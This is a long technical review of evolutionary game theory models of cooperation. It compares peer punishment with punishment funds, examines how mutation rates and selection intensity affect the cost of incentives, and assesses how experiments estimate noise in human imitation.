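
The example meets this condition, with 6 on the left side and 14 on the right. This agrees with the change in ranking that Wu and colleagues found in this game. If defectors can retaliate, so that imposing a fine costs as much as paying one, the right side is zero and punishers are never the most common.

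### Mutation makes punishing a disadvantage

Drift between punishers and cooperators happens only when there are no defectors. If mutation keeps producing defectors, punishers keep losing payoff by punishing them, and selection starts to favour the cooperators who don't punish.

A rough calculation shows how soon this matters. At β = 10, a defector among punishers lasts about one generation, so the share of defectors roughly equals the rate at which players spontaneously start to defect. Treating the punishers' average disadvantage as constant gives the following chances for one cooperator among 100 punishers:

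| Rate of new defectors | Punisher's average disadvantage | Chance that cooperators replace the punishers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 1.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 11% |

In the last row, punishers give up less than 1% of the payoff of 2 that each player earns under full cooperation. This loss makes cooperators 11 times as likely to replace them, because cooperators earn slightly more than punishers in every comparison as they spread from one player to a hundred.

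Under weaker selection the decline also speeds up as it proceeds. At β = 1, a new defector and the players who copy it are present for a total of about 1.1 generations if everybody else punishes, 1.5 if only half of the players punish, and more than 5 if a fifth do. The remaining punishers have to pay to punish them for all of that time.

Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, emphasise that punishers are at only a small disadvantage to cooperators who don't punish when defectors are rare. In the example above, a punisher earns 0.6 less than a cooperator if half the population defects, but only 0.012 less if 1% does. A cooperator's disadvantage to a defector, by contrast, stays the same however common defection is. A force too weak to protect cooperation directly may therefore be strong enough to preserve punishment, which then protects cooperation.

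In Boyd and colleagues' model, competition between groups offsets the cost of punishing. Groups with more cooperation tend to win conflicts, and their behaviour replaces that of the losers. Conformism, a tendency to copy whatever is common, can also preserve punishment, but as Hauert and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain how punishers become common. In a single well-mixed population where people copy only successful behaviour, neither group competition nor conformism offsets the cost.

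Mutation can have the opposite effect if people interact only with neighbours. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) places players on a square grid and sets r to 3.5, low enough for defectors to displace cooperators on the grid. Without mutation, a population that starts with 60% punishers and 40% cooperators barely changes for a very long time. A mutation rate of one in a million is enough for punishers to win quickly. Defectors appear among the cooperators and replace them, and punishers then replace the defectors. On the grid, a cluster of cooperators has to face defectors without help from punishers, whereas punishers in a well-mixed population protect every cooperator equally. Mutation helps only when it is rare. At rates of about 0.01, it breaks up the clusters and defectors take over most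 of the grid.

At much higher mutation rates, cooperators can become the most common type even in the compulsory well-mixed game, as Traulsen and colleagues found in simulations. *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015) reports a similar pattern, with cooperators making up as much as half of the population.

Hauert and colleagues say frequent mutation helps punishers, because a supply of defectors keeps them active and stops cooperators from undermining them. This explanation works best if punishers also fine cooperators who fail to punish, because punishers can identify these cooperators only when there is a defector to punish. Without such fines, every defector makes punishing more expensive. Punishers in the exploration simulations were barely more common than defectors.

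### When people can stay out

The main result of Hauert and colleagues is that punishment can become established if participation is voluntary. They add a fourth type, the non-participant, who earns a fixed income of 1 from another activity. This is less than the 2 each player earns when everybody contributes, but more than the 0 each earns when everybody defects.

Non-participants therefore take over from defectors. A lone cooperator or punisher among them has no partner and also earns 1, so whether anyone copies this player before he or she gives up is a matter of chance. Once there are two contributors, they occasionally meet. In a group of two, r = 3 is larger than the number of players, so each contributor gets back more than he or she put in and the dilemma disappears. Contributors then spread. If they are cooperators, defectors soon follow and the cycle begins again, but if they are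 punishers, cooperation lasts until drift removes them.

For a population of 100 in the small-mutation limit, Hauert and colleagues calculate these shares of time:

| | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory game | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Voluntary, without punishers | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Voluntary, with punishers | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Voluntary, punishers also fine non-participants | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

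Fining people who stay out makes matters worse, because punishers then find it harder to spread among them.

The 72% depends on noise in copying. If players never copy anyone who is doing worse, Traulsen and colleagues show that a population of M players spends a share

(M + 2)/(M + 8)

of its time with punishers only. That is 67% for 10 players, 94% for 100 and 99.4% for 1,000. The formula follows from how long each state lasts. Cooperation, defection and non-participation each end after about three mutations, while punishment ends after about 3M, because only cooperators can replace punishers and they succeed once in M attempts. Non-participation gives way to punishment about half the time. A larger population doesn't make punishers any more successful in the game, but it slows the drift that removes them.

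### Paying in advance

Punishers in these models pay only when they catch somebody, which is called peer punishment. In pool punishment, players pay into a fund before the game, much as taxpayers finance a police force, and the fund then fines the defectors. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares the two.

They use a slightly different public goods game, in which a contribution of 1 becomes 3 and goes entirely to the other four players. A peer punisher pays 0.7 to impose a fine of 0.7 on a defector. A player who supports the fund pays 0.7 before every game, and each supporter in the group adds 0.7 to a defector's fine. The fund can also impose second-order punishment, which means that contributors who don't pay into it receive the same fine as defectors. The payoffs in a population where everybody else punishes are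 then:

| | Punisher | Lone defector | Lone cooperator who doesn't punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Fund that fines only defectors | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Fund that also fines non-payers | 1.3 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

When everyone cooperates, peer punishment costs nothing, while the fund takes 0.7 of the 2 that each player could earn. A fund that fines only defectors is also less stable than peer punishment. Any cooperator who stops paying into it immediately earns 0.7 more, so the fund loses supporters because others copy that choice rather than through slow drift.

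The last row shows why a fund can still be more stable. Its record of who has paid exposes second-order free-riders even when everybody contributes to the public good. Peer punishers can identify them only when a defector is present, so adding second-order punishment to peer punishment makes no difference in the small-mutation limit, where punishers, cooperators and defectors rarely meet all at once.

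When participation is voluntary and players never copy anyone who is doing worse, a population of 100 with only one kind of punishment available spends 94% of its time in peer punishment, 14% with a fund that fines only defectors, or practically all of it with a fund that also fines non-payers (second-order punishment). When peer punishment and a fund are both available, peer punishers win without second-order punishment and the fund wins with it. If participation is compulsory, Sigmund and colleagues find that defectors prevail under either arrangement.

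The fund prevails over peer punishment even though it makes people poorer, a result Sigmund and colleagues summarise as "Efficiency is traded for stability." With the payoffs above, average income is 1.94 under peer punishment, even counting the periods when cooperation breaks down, and 1.3 under the fund. The fund still prevails because players compare themselves with others in their own population, where nobody can do better by leaving it.

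That stability matters more when there is mutation. In simulations with β = 10, a mutation rate of about 0.01 destroyed peer punishment and left mostly non-participants, whereas the fund with second-order punishment survived much higher rates. Hauert and colleagues found their small-mutation results reliable up to rates of about 1/M, which is also 0.01 for 100 players. But their punishers pay 0.3 per fine instead of 0.7, and their players respond less strongly to payoffs, so each defector puts less pressure on people to stop punishing. By the same rough calculation, at a mutation rate of 0.01, cooperators in Sigmund and colleagues' model are about seven times as likely to displace peer punishers as they would be through drift.

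People seem willing to pay for a punishment fund. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most participants chose pool punishment over peer punishment when the fund also fined those who didn't punish.

### When mutation can produce every strategy

Sigmund and colleagues assume that funds fine only people who withhold a contribution. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) drops this assumption. Its players can support a fund that fines defectors, a fund that fines cooperators, both or neither. They also choose whether to contribute in each of the four resulting situations. This gives 4 × 16 = 64 strategies, plus a 65th, which is to stay out of the game. The simulations use 50 players, a mutation rate of 0.001 and strong selection.

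If players cannot see which funds exist, only nine strategies remain. Some defectors then pay to fine cooperators, which increases their lead over the people they are displacing. These defectors never become common, but allowing them lowers cooperation by about six percentage points because they help end periods in which people contribute without punishing.

If players can see the funds before they decide, the population instead settles into a mixture of supporters, who pay 0.7 for a fund against defectors, and opportunists, who pay nothing and contribute only if their group has such a fund. One supporter is enough to set up the fund.

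With r = 3 and c = 1, supporters always earn 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. Opportunists earn 2 if at least one of the other four players is a supporter and 0 otherwise. If x is the share of opportunists, they earn 2(1 − x⁴) on average. The two types do equally well when

x⁴ = 0.7/2 = 0.35,

so x is 77%. The other 23% are supporters, and 73% of groups contain at least one of them and therefore cooperate. The full simulation with all 65 strategies gives the same two figures.

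Most players here are second-order free-riders, but they cannot take over. If supporters become rarer, more groups go without a fund, so opportunists earn less and supporters increase again. Selection therefore keeps the share of supporters stable, whereas only the slowness of drift protects peer punishers. Unconditional defectors earn less than the residents because they are fined, and people who support a fund against cooperators also earn less.

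A visible fund also removes two requirements. Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014), in *Sanctions as honest signals*, find that without a visible signal, a fund is stable only with second-order punishment and can evolve only if people may stay out. García and Traulsen's mixture needs neither, but it depends on everybody seeing the fund correctly. An opportunist who overlooked the fund would defect and pay the fine.

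### Who bears the cost

The three arrangements can be compared by how far they leave people below the 2 per head that costless full cooperation would provide. Part of the shortfall is money spent on punishment, and the rest is cooperation that doesn't take place. The figures below follow from the long-run results for strong selection and very rare mutation, with 100 players in the models of peer punishment and the fund:

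| | Spent on punishment | Lost cooperation | Total per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment, voluntary game | almost 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Peer punishment, compulsory game | almost 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Fund that also fines non-payers, voluntary game | 0.70 | almost 0 | 0.70 |
| Visible fund with opportunists | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Under peer punishment, only the punishers pay to maintain cooperation. With Sigmund and colleagues' figures, each punisher pays 2.8y when a share y of the population defects, so peer punishment costs its supporters less than the fund would unless more than a quarter of the population defects. The much larger cost falls on everybody when punishers have disappeared and cooperation collapses. The long-run average of this cost doesn't shrink as mutation becomes rarer, because collapse and recovery slow down in the same proportion.

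The fund with second-order punishment spreads the cost equally. With a visible fund, only the supporters pay, but the opportunists lose just as much from playing in groups where nobody has paid. The population ends up no better off than if everybody had supported the fund.

A deterministic model without mutation would give the right cost for a punishment fund that everyone supports, because players pay 0.70 whether or not anyone defects. For peer punishment, it would give a cost of zero. The actual loss from peer punishment is small if players can leave the game and equals the entire benefit of cooperation if they can't.

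## How noisy is human behaviour in experiments?

The costs calculated so far depend heavily on β and µ, whose values were assumed. For example, at a fixed incentive and µ = 0.01, lowering β from 10 to 0.1 makes punishment about 26 times as expensive. Duong and Han cite four studies as evidence that each population has its own intensity of selection. One measured β from individual decisions, and the other three looked for values at which a model reproduces the average or broad pattern of people's behaviour.

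### Measuring imitation directly

*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) directly measured the noise in human behaviour. The experiment placed 400 first-semester biology students from three German universities in 25 groups of 16. Each player had four neighbours on a 4 × 4 grid with no edges, and in each of 25 rounds chose whether to cooperate or defect with all four at once. After each round, players saw what each neighbour had done and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, while in the other ten they changed every round.

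Two cooperators earned 30 cents each, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator nothing. This is a donation game with a benefit of 30 cents and a cost of 10 cents, with 10 cents added to every payoff. With four neighbours, a player always earned 40 cents more per round by defecting than by cooperating.

To separate imitation from spontaneous change, Traulsen and colleagues sorted the 5,760 decisions made in the groups with fixed neighbours. In 1,445 of them, all four neighbours had done the same as the player, so the player had no other strategy to copy and any switch was spontaneous. Cooperators switched with a probability of 0.28 ± 0.07 and defectors with 0.25 ± 0.01. The figure for cooperators is based on only 45 decisions, because few cooperators had four cooperating neighbours.

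In the other 4,315 cases, at least one neighbour had chosen differently. Traulsen and colleagues took the best-earning of these neighbours as the role model and fitted the Fermi rule to the players' decisions. With payoffs in euros, they obtained β = 1.20 ± 0.25. By this estimate, a player has a 62% chance of switching if the role model earned 40 cents more, and a 77% chance if the role model earned a euro more.

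The standard Fermi rule treats cooperators and defectors alike, but when Traulsen and colleagues fitted separate curves to the students' behaviour, the probability of switching at equal payoffs was 53% for cooperators and 31% for defectors.

The separation between imitation and spontaneous change is also incomplete. According to the fitted curve, a defector switches 20% of the time when their best-earning cooperative neighbour earned 60 cents less than the defector did, but defectors with no cooperative neighbour switched 25% of the time. If people explored at a constant rate regardless of payoffs, as Traulsen and colleagues assume, the first figure could not be lower than the second.

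At the start of the game, 38% of the students' decisions did not match the rule of copying the highest earner in the neighbourhood. That share fell by about 4% per round, to roughly 15% by the end. Simulated players who either followed this rule or chose at random, in the same changing proportions, reproduced the students' average level of cooperation, which started at 70% and then declined.

### Do people copy those who earn more?

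Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed data from the same 400 players and found less evidence of imitation. About 75% of decisions matched what the best-earning neighbour had just done, but that neighbour was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, appeared to be imitating.

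To check how much of the match with the imitation rule was coincidence, the researchers kept every player's decisions and shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times. Players could not have imitated neighbours assigned afterwards, yet the shuffled data matched the rule almost as often as the real data. The small difference was statistically significant in this experiment, but not in an earlier one that used the same test.

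The decisions also fit a rule that doesn't involve payoffs, which Grujić and colleagues call "moody conditional cooperation". When more of their neighbours had cooperated, players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again, but players who had just defected were less likely to cooperate.

The payoffs of the game make this rule hard to distinguish from imitation. A cooperator with few cooperative neighbours earns much less than nearby defectors, and both rules predict that such a player will often switch. A defector with many cooperative neighbours earns much more than nearby cooperators, and both rules predict that this player will rarely switch. The fitted β of 1.20 may therefore partly reflect how players respond to other people's cooperation rather than to their earnings.

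Some theorists have replaced imitation altogether. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025) uses introspection, the rule from Foster and colleagues' model in which players look only at their own payoffs. It argues that copying makes less sense when people have different partners, because a strategy that works for one player may not work for another.

Introspection alone doesn't fit the German students' behaviour either. Defecting would always have earned them 40 cents more, so under the Fermi version of this rule cooperators should switch to defection more than half the time, but only 28% of those whose neighbours all cooperated switched. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (2021) leaves open which rule people use. It suggests experiments that control what players can see, or record what they ask to see, since imitation, unlike self-evaluation,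 requires information about others.

### Values chosen to match average behaviour

The other three studies look for model settings that reproduce experimental results. In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013), proposers can offer any share of the money and responders can demand any minimum. In experiments, average offers typically lie between 30% and 50% of the money, and average demands between 20% and 35%. Rand and colleagues simulated 100 players at mutation rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and looked for intensities of selection at which both averages fell within these ranges.

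They found a range of suitable selection intensities (β) at each mutation rate (µ). Higher mutation rates required stronger selection, because mutation adds randomness and selection reduces it. Average behaviour therefore cannot determine β and µ separately, so a value of one is meaningful only together with the assumed value of the other.

Rand and colleagues also tested their explanation in a survey experiment with 140 people recruited online. Participants who found it less clear which people around them were successful made higher offers and higher demands, as the model predicts for weak selection. Those who considered first impressions less accurate, a proxy for inconsistent behaviour around them, made higher offers but not higher demands, as the model predicts for frequent mutation. These correlations support the direction of the effects but don't give values for β or µ.

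Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, object that a match with average offers is almost guaranteed. Without selection, offers and demands average 50%, the middle of the possible range. Strong selection pushes both towards zero, so any average between zero and 50% will result from some intermediate intensity. Rand and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by pointing out that the most common strategy in their simulations was also fair, which would not follow if drift had merely pulled the average upwards.

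Akdeniz and van Veelen attribute the result mainly to how new strategies arise. A mutant in the original model picks any offer and demand at random, so mutants are on average much more generous and demanding than the players they replace. When they limited each mutation to at most ten percentage points, weaker selection produced the same averages. The estimate of β therefore depends on the assumed size of mutations as well as their frequency.

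The models also fail to match how individual answers are distributed. They predict that very low demands are the most common and that higher demands become steadily rarer, but experiments do not find this pattern. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, also argue that weak selection and frequent mutation cannot explain all the patterns in the data. They ask why selection should be weak for something as important to survival as dividing resources. This objection applies to the genetic reading of the models, but in the cultural reading β describes how people learn from others, which need not depend on what matters for survival.

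*Generosity motivated by acceptance* (Zisis, Di Guida and colleagues, 2015) fitted a similar model to its own experiment with 292 students in the Netherlands. One player, the dictator, divided 10 experimental currency units (ECU) and had to give the receiver at least 1. In the ordinary version, dictators gave 2.2 ECU on average. In the "anticipation game", receivers could first look at a dictator's last three donations and refuse to play, which left both with nothing. Average donations then rose to 4.2 ECU, or to 3.5 if receivers had only a 50% chance of seeing the past donations.

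With 100 players in each role and µ = 0.01, Zisis and colleagues found that β ≈ 0.0063 per ECU came closest to the average donations in all versions. This suggests that β doesn't simply change from game to game. However, the calculation uses the small-mutation limit, in which µ cancels, so the experiment provides no evidence for a mutation rate of 0.01.

*Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) studied 41 groups of six students in Brussels. Each player had 40 experimental monetary units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round. If a group collected less than 120, its members had a 90% chance of losing their remaining money. Players who didn't know exactly when the game would end contributed earlier, and more of them gave either more or less than the fair share of 20.

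The model has a population of 50 and five simple strategies, such as giving nothing or giving 4 as long as the others contribute. At β = 0.004, it reproduces the trends in the experiment, including the growth of reciprocal strategies and the more unequal contributions. The parameters listed for this result do not include a mutation rate.

### Putting the estimates on one scale

Published values of β range from 0.004 to 1.20, but much of the difference comes from the units of payoff. Zisis and colleagues paid one euro for 30 ECU, so their β of 0.0063 per ECU is 0.19 per euro. This conversion reduces the gap between their value and the German experiment's 1.20 from a factor of 190 to a factor of about six.

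Converting everything to euros does not make the experiments comparable, because a euro matters more in a game played for cents. The table therefore rescales β so that the cost of cooperating counts as 1, as in the running example. Depending on the experiment, this cost is the amount that a less cooperative player saves by defecting for one round, by giving 1 ECU instead of 4.2, or by contributing nothing instead of the fair share of 20 EMU.

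| Study | Published β | Amount saved | Rescaled β | Chance of copying the player who saves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 1.20 per euro | €0.40 | 0.48 | 62% |
| Zisis and colleagues | 0.0063 per ECU | 3.2 ECU | 0.02 | 50.5% |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | 0.004 per EMU | 20 EMU | 0.08 | 52% |

The last two values come from models of whole populations, where small biases in individual choices add up, so payoffs can matter even if each person seems hardly to notice them. In the ordinary dictator game with very rare mutation, a donation that costs 1 ECU less is exp(β(N − 1)) times as common, which is 1.87 times for β = 0.0063 and N = 100. The average donation in the model is then 2.1 ECU, close to the 2.2 ECU in the experiment.

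The data therefore determine only the product β(N − 1), so the estimate of β depends on the N the researchers chose. An average session had about 18 participants, or nine dictators. With N = 9 instead of 100, the same donations would imply a β of 0.078 per ECU, or 2.3 per euro. That is higher than the estimate from the German experiment, so the apparent difference between the two studies could come entirely from the assumed population size. An institution that takes β from a fitted model would need to use the same population size or rescale β for its own.

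The value of β also changes when a model includes more of people's reasons. Dictators in the anticipation game gave more because they wanted future receivers to accept them. In the last round, when nobody would see their donation, they gave only what dictators gave in the ordinary game. The basic model omits this concern for the future and predicts many donations above half the endowment, which were rare in the experiment. When Zisis and colleagues added the concern to the model, it fitted the distribution of donations better, and the β needed to match the average rose because some of the apparent noise had been concern for the future.

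### Which approximation do the measured rates support?

When a mutation rate is fitted to an experiment, a switch that counts as spontaneous may be an experiment by the player, a slip or a deliberate choice. Traulsen and colleagues note that a player surrounded by cooperators may defect to earn the highest possible payoff, or because they expect a neighbour to defect soon. A defector surrounded by defectors may switch to try to restart cooperation. In the models, incentives don't affect the mutation rate µ, but a large enough punishment could well discourage somebody who defects to earn more.

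Even with this reservation, the measured rates are far too high for the small-mutation limit to apply. The condition derived earlier requires µ to be well below 0.02 in a group of 16 and 0.002 in the running example. The students switched spontaneously about a quarter of the time. If the share of unexplained decisions had continued to fall by 4% per round, it would have reached 0.01 after about 95 rounds and 0.002 after about 135. Grujić and colleagues found that spontaneous switching declined but remained substantial throughout the 25 rounds.

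The large-population equation with mutation is the better of the two approximations at such rates. The table shows its results for the running example with the rescaled β of 0.48. A mutation rate of 0.25 is close to the measured rate of spontaneous switching, 0.15 is roughly the share of unexplained decisions at the end of the experiment, and 0.01 is a common assumption in models.

| µ | Cooperators without an incentive | Cooperators with θ = 1.52 | Punishment cost per head and generation | Defectors left by an unlimited punishment |
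|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 92% | 0.12 | 1% |
| 0.15 | 35% | 58% | 0.63 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 41% | 54% | 0.69 | 23% |

The small-mutation limit predicts almost 100% cooperation under the incentive in every row. But at µ = 0.25, the incentive raises cooperation by only 13 percentage points, and the institution has to punish nearly half the population in every generation.

These figures apply better to people still learning a game than to members of a long-established institution, who may explore much less. The small-mutation limit could be adequate for those members, but the institution would need to measure how often they change their behaviour before relying on the limit.

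## When does noise lower the cost or help cooperation?

Without mutation, a population of defectors cannot start to cooperate, however large the incentive is, because players switch strategies only by copying each other. Mutation supplies the first cooperators.

In the running example with µ = 0.001 and an incentive of 1.52, the average wait for a cooperator whose strategy takes over is about 200 generations at β = 0.1 and 25 at β = 1. With µ = 0.00001, these waits are a hundred times as long.

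A higher mutation rate shortens the wait, which saves money if the institution keeps punishing everyone in the meantime. At β = 0.1, waiting then costs about 31,000 with µ = 0.001, but 3.1 million with µ = 0.00001. If the institution pays only while there is a cooperator, a higher mutation rate mainly saves time.

Once cooperation is established, the same mutation rate raises the cost of maintaining it. For an institution that punishes permanently over 1,000 generations, the total cost of waiting for cooperation and then maintaining it is lowest at a mutation rate of about 0.002, both at β = 0.1 and at β = 1. At lower rates, the institution spends too much before cooperation gets started.

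The time it takes for cooperation to appear depends on how often defectors spontaneously try it, while maintaining it depends on how often cooperators try defection. Most models give both the same probability, but Foster and colleagues let them differ in their model of players who look only at their own payoffs. With a selection intensity of β = 1 and a cooperation cost of 1, only 27% of players cooperate without mutation or incentives. If players spontaneously choose cooperation with probability 0.4 and defection with probability 0.05 when they update, 55% cooperate, again without incentives.

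Mutation can also help cooperation among players who meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier moves. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) simulates a repeated donation game and finds that periods of defection become shorter as mutation becomes more frequent. Periods of cooperation also become shorter with 100 players, but they stay the same or become longer with 500 or 1,000. In large populations under strong selection, a wide range of mutation rates produces almost complete cooperation, but cooperation collapses at very high rates.

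### When people misjudge payoffs

Mistakes about other people's payoffs can lower the cost of incentives. Wang and colleagues (2026) study these errors in a donation game in which an institution rewards cooperators and punishes defectors at the same time. A share p of the incentive θ goes to the reward and the rest to the punishment.

Players know their own payoffs but misjudge those of others. A cooperator sees a defector's payoff as (1 − e_C) times its true value, and a defector sees a cooperator's payoff as (1 − e_D) times its true value. The errors e_C and e_D, which the paper calls α and β, lie between −1 and 1. A value of 0.5 means players see half of the true payoff, and −0.5 means they see one and a half times the true payoff. Every player makes an error of this size every time, although the paper sometimes calls e_C and e_D probabilities.

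For a large population under weak selection, the share of cooperators then changes at the rate

dx/dt = (β/4)·x(1 − x)·[(2 − e_D)Π_C − (2 − e_C)Π_D],

where the payoffs include the incentive. Without errors, the square bracket is twice the net advantage. As in the models without errors, the cheapest incentive is twice the smallest one that would stop cooperation from falling:

θ = 2[(2 − e_D)c − (e_C − e_D)bx]/L, with L = 2 − e_C + (e_C − e_D)p.

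With unequal errors, this incentive varies with the share of cooperators. The institution minimises J, the total of its squared spending on the way to a target. Errors reduce J if

2(2 − e_D) − L² < 2(e_C − e_D)·bB/(cA).

A and B are positive numbers that depend on p, the starting share and the target. In one of the paper's numerical examples, b = 2, c = 1, the institution divides the incentive equally between rewards and punishments, and cooperation has to rise from 10% to 90%. B is then half of A, and the condition simplifies to

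(e_C + e_D)² > 8e_D.

Errors therefore reduce the cost whenever defectors overestimate cooperators' payoffs, which makes e_D negative. The formulas give these costs for the example:

| Cooperators see defectors' payoffs as | Defectors see cooperators' payoffs as | J compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the true value | 150% | 0.75 |
| 150% | 150% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.04 |
| 150% | 50% | 1.25 |
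| 50% | 50% | 1.33 |

Equal errors have the same effect as changing the intensity of selection, β. If e_C = e_D = e, the square bracket becomes (2 − e)(Π_C − Π_D), which is the same as multiplying β by 1 − e/2. People who see everyone else's payoff as 50% higher respond to incentives as if β were 25% higher, so the transition is faster and costs 20% less.

Unequal errors can reduce the incentive needed to sustain cooperation. In the first row of the table, cooperators underestimate what they would gain by defecting, and defectors overestimate what cooperators earn. When nearly everyone cooperates, the incentive then only has to exceed 0.25 to preserve cooperation, compared with 1 without errors. This bias would therefore also lower the maintenance cost, which J doesn't include.

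The same bias makes it harder to start cooperation. When cooperators are rare, their payoffs before the incentive are negative, and the bias exaggerates these losses, so the incentive must exceed 1.25. Raising cooperation from 1% to 50% would cost 10% more than without errors, even though raising it from 10% to 90% costs 25% less.

These results also depend on which payoff counts as zero, because the errors are proportional to payoffs. Adding 1 to every payoff makes no difference under the ordinary Fermi rule, but with proportional errors it would lower the required incentive from 1.25 to 0.75. To predict the saving, an institution would have to know which payoff people regard as zero.

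Wang and colleagues also searched numerically for the largest saving and found it when the institution uses only rewards, cooperators see defectors' payoffs as zero and defectors see cooperators' payoffs as twice their true value. With the b = 2 and c = 1 of the paper's figures, however, the formula gives a negative cost here, which is impossible for a sum of squares. The formula holds only if cooperation always needs an incentive, but in this case cooperation would spread without an incentive once it exceeded 75%. An institution that stopped paying at that point could still reduce J by about 99%.

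All of these savings come from systematic bias. If players overestimated and underestimated payoffs equally often, the errors would cancel out in a large population under weak selection. Under stronger selection, these errors would flatten the Fermi curve and make people respond less to incentives, which would raise the cost. In the paper's calculations for stronger selection, J falls as the intensity of selection rises, which is consistent with this.

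### Totals that depend on when counting stops

In 2024, Duong and colleagues ran simulations with six players, b = 2, c = 1 and selection intensities of 1, 5 and 10. When the institution rewarded only a lone cooperator, the total cost fell as the mutation rate rose. When it rewarded all cooperators, the total fell at low selection intensities but followed a more complicated pattern at high ones. The simulations count costs only until the population is uniform, so a lower total doesn't mean that cooperation is cheaper to maintain.

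The printed formula doesn't match this way of counting. For rare mutation, the matrix U in the cost formula covers only the mixed compositions. For general mutation rates, both the preprint and the journal version by Duong and colleagues invert I − U over all compositions, from 0 to N cooperators.

The matrix I − U has no inverse. The probabilities in each row of U add up to 1, because the population must either keep its composition or change to another. Multiplying I − U by a column of ones therefore gives a column of zeros, which is impossible for a matrix with an inverse.

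A formula for the total until the population is uniform has to leave out the two uniform states, and it doesn't generally produce a lower cost at higher mutation rates. The calculation is easiest for an incentive of 1.4, which exactly cancels the payoff gap for six players and so gives the same result at every β. The table compares three ways of counting for an institution that rewards all cooperators whenever both strategies are present:

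| µ | From one cooperator until the population is uniform | From full defection until everyone cooperates | Long-run average per update step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 60θ | 360θ | Close to 0 |
| 0.01 | 63θ | 355θ | 0.66θ |
| 0.1 | 85θ | 336θ | 2.3θ |

As the mutation rate rises, total spending on incentives until everyone uses the same strategy also rises, because mutation keeps bringing back the strategy that is about to disappear. However, total spending until everyone cooperates falls slightly. If spending is counted indefinitely, the average cost per step rises from almost nothing to 2.3θ, because the population spends more of its time with both strategies present.

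When the institution rewards only a lone cooperator, more mutation lowers the total it pays before the population becomes uniform. Under neutral drift, this total falls from 12θ to 9.4θ as µ rises from close to zero to 0.1, because the population spends less time with exactly one cooperator. Each stay in that state lasts 4.4 steps on average instead of 7.2.

### When payoffs fluctuate

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, study a population in which a random shock changes everyone's payoffs at each update step. The shocks average to zero, but they can stop defection from taking over completely.

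In the donation game, suppose that the shocks are proportional to the payoffs and have a relative standard deviation v. Players choose role models with probabilities proportional to exponential fitness, as in the Moran process. In a large population, cooperators and defectors then coexist if

v² > 2/(βc).

The share of cooperators settles at

x = 1/2 − 1/(βcv²),

which is always below 50%. With c = 1 and β = 0.1, the standard deviation must be about 4.5 times the payoffs themselves. Shocks of that size reverse the game about 41% of the time, so that cooperators earn more than defectors. At β = 1, a standard deviation of 1.4 times the payoffs is enough. (The result also holds when shocks persist for some time, as long as the environment changes much faster than the population.)

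Fluctuations help cooperators while they are rare because a good period raises the number of new cooperators more than an equally bad period lowers it. If a shock makes each cooperator twice as likely as a defector to be copied, that number nearly doubles. An equally large shock in the other direction only halves it. The average of 2 and 1/2 is 1.25, so the fluctuations raise the cooperators' average growth. Defectors benefit in the same way when cooperators are the majority.

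Fluctuations therefore pull the population towards an even split, much as mutation does, and they can make incentives either cheaper or more expensive. Take c = 1 and shocks with βv² = 4, which keep 25% of players cooperating without an institution. An incentive of constant size would change the share of cooperators to

x = 1/2 + (θ − 1)/4.

A target of 40% cooperation requires an incentive of only 0.6, which is a saving because without fluctuations cooperation would disappear at any incentive below 1. But an incentive of 1.52 gives only 63% cooperation, and full cooperation requires 3. For targets above 50%, the institution has to pay more than in a stable environment. It also has to keep paying even if there is no mutation.

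Neither effect appears in the running example. Wang and colleagues show that fluctuations don't change the direction of evolution if players compare payoffs in pairs, as they do under the Fermi rule. A good period then helps cooperators exactly as much as an equally bad period helps defectors.

When selection is stronger, payoff fluctuations under the Fermi rule make incentives less effective. Suppose β = 1 and the cooperators' payoff lead of 0.5 randomly rises or falls by 2 at each step. A defector's average tendency to switch back to cooperation then exceeds a cooperator's tendency to defect by 0.107, compared with 0.245 without fluctuations. In a large population, this raises the cost of maintaining cooperation through punishment from 6.2µ to about 14µ per individual per generation.

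### When cooperation increases the population

Most models of incentives keep the number of players fixed, but cooperation can allow more individuals to survive. *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (Constable, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) studies microbes that produce a substance that helps all their neighbours reproduce. Producers have a slightly lower birth rate because production uses energy. In a deterministic model, non-producers always take over, although the population then shrinks.

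The size of a finite population affects how easily a mutant can take over. Suppose a population of only non-producers has N_D members, and a population of only producers has a larger number, N_C. If production costs nothing, a single producer among non-producers takes over by neutral drift with probability 1/N_D, while a single non-producer among producers takes over with the smaller probability 1/N_C.

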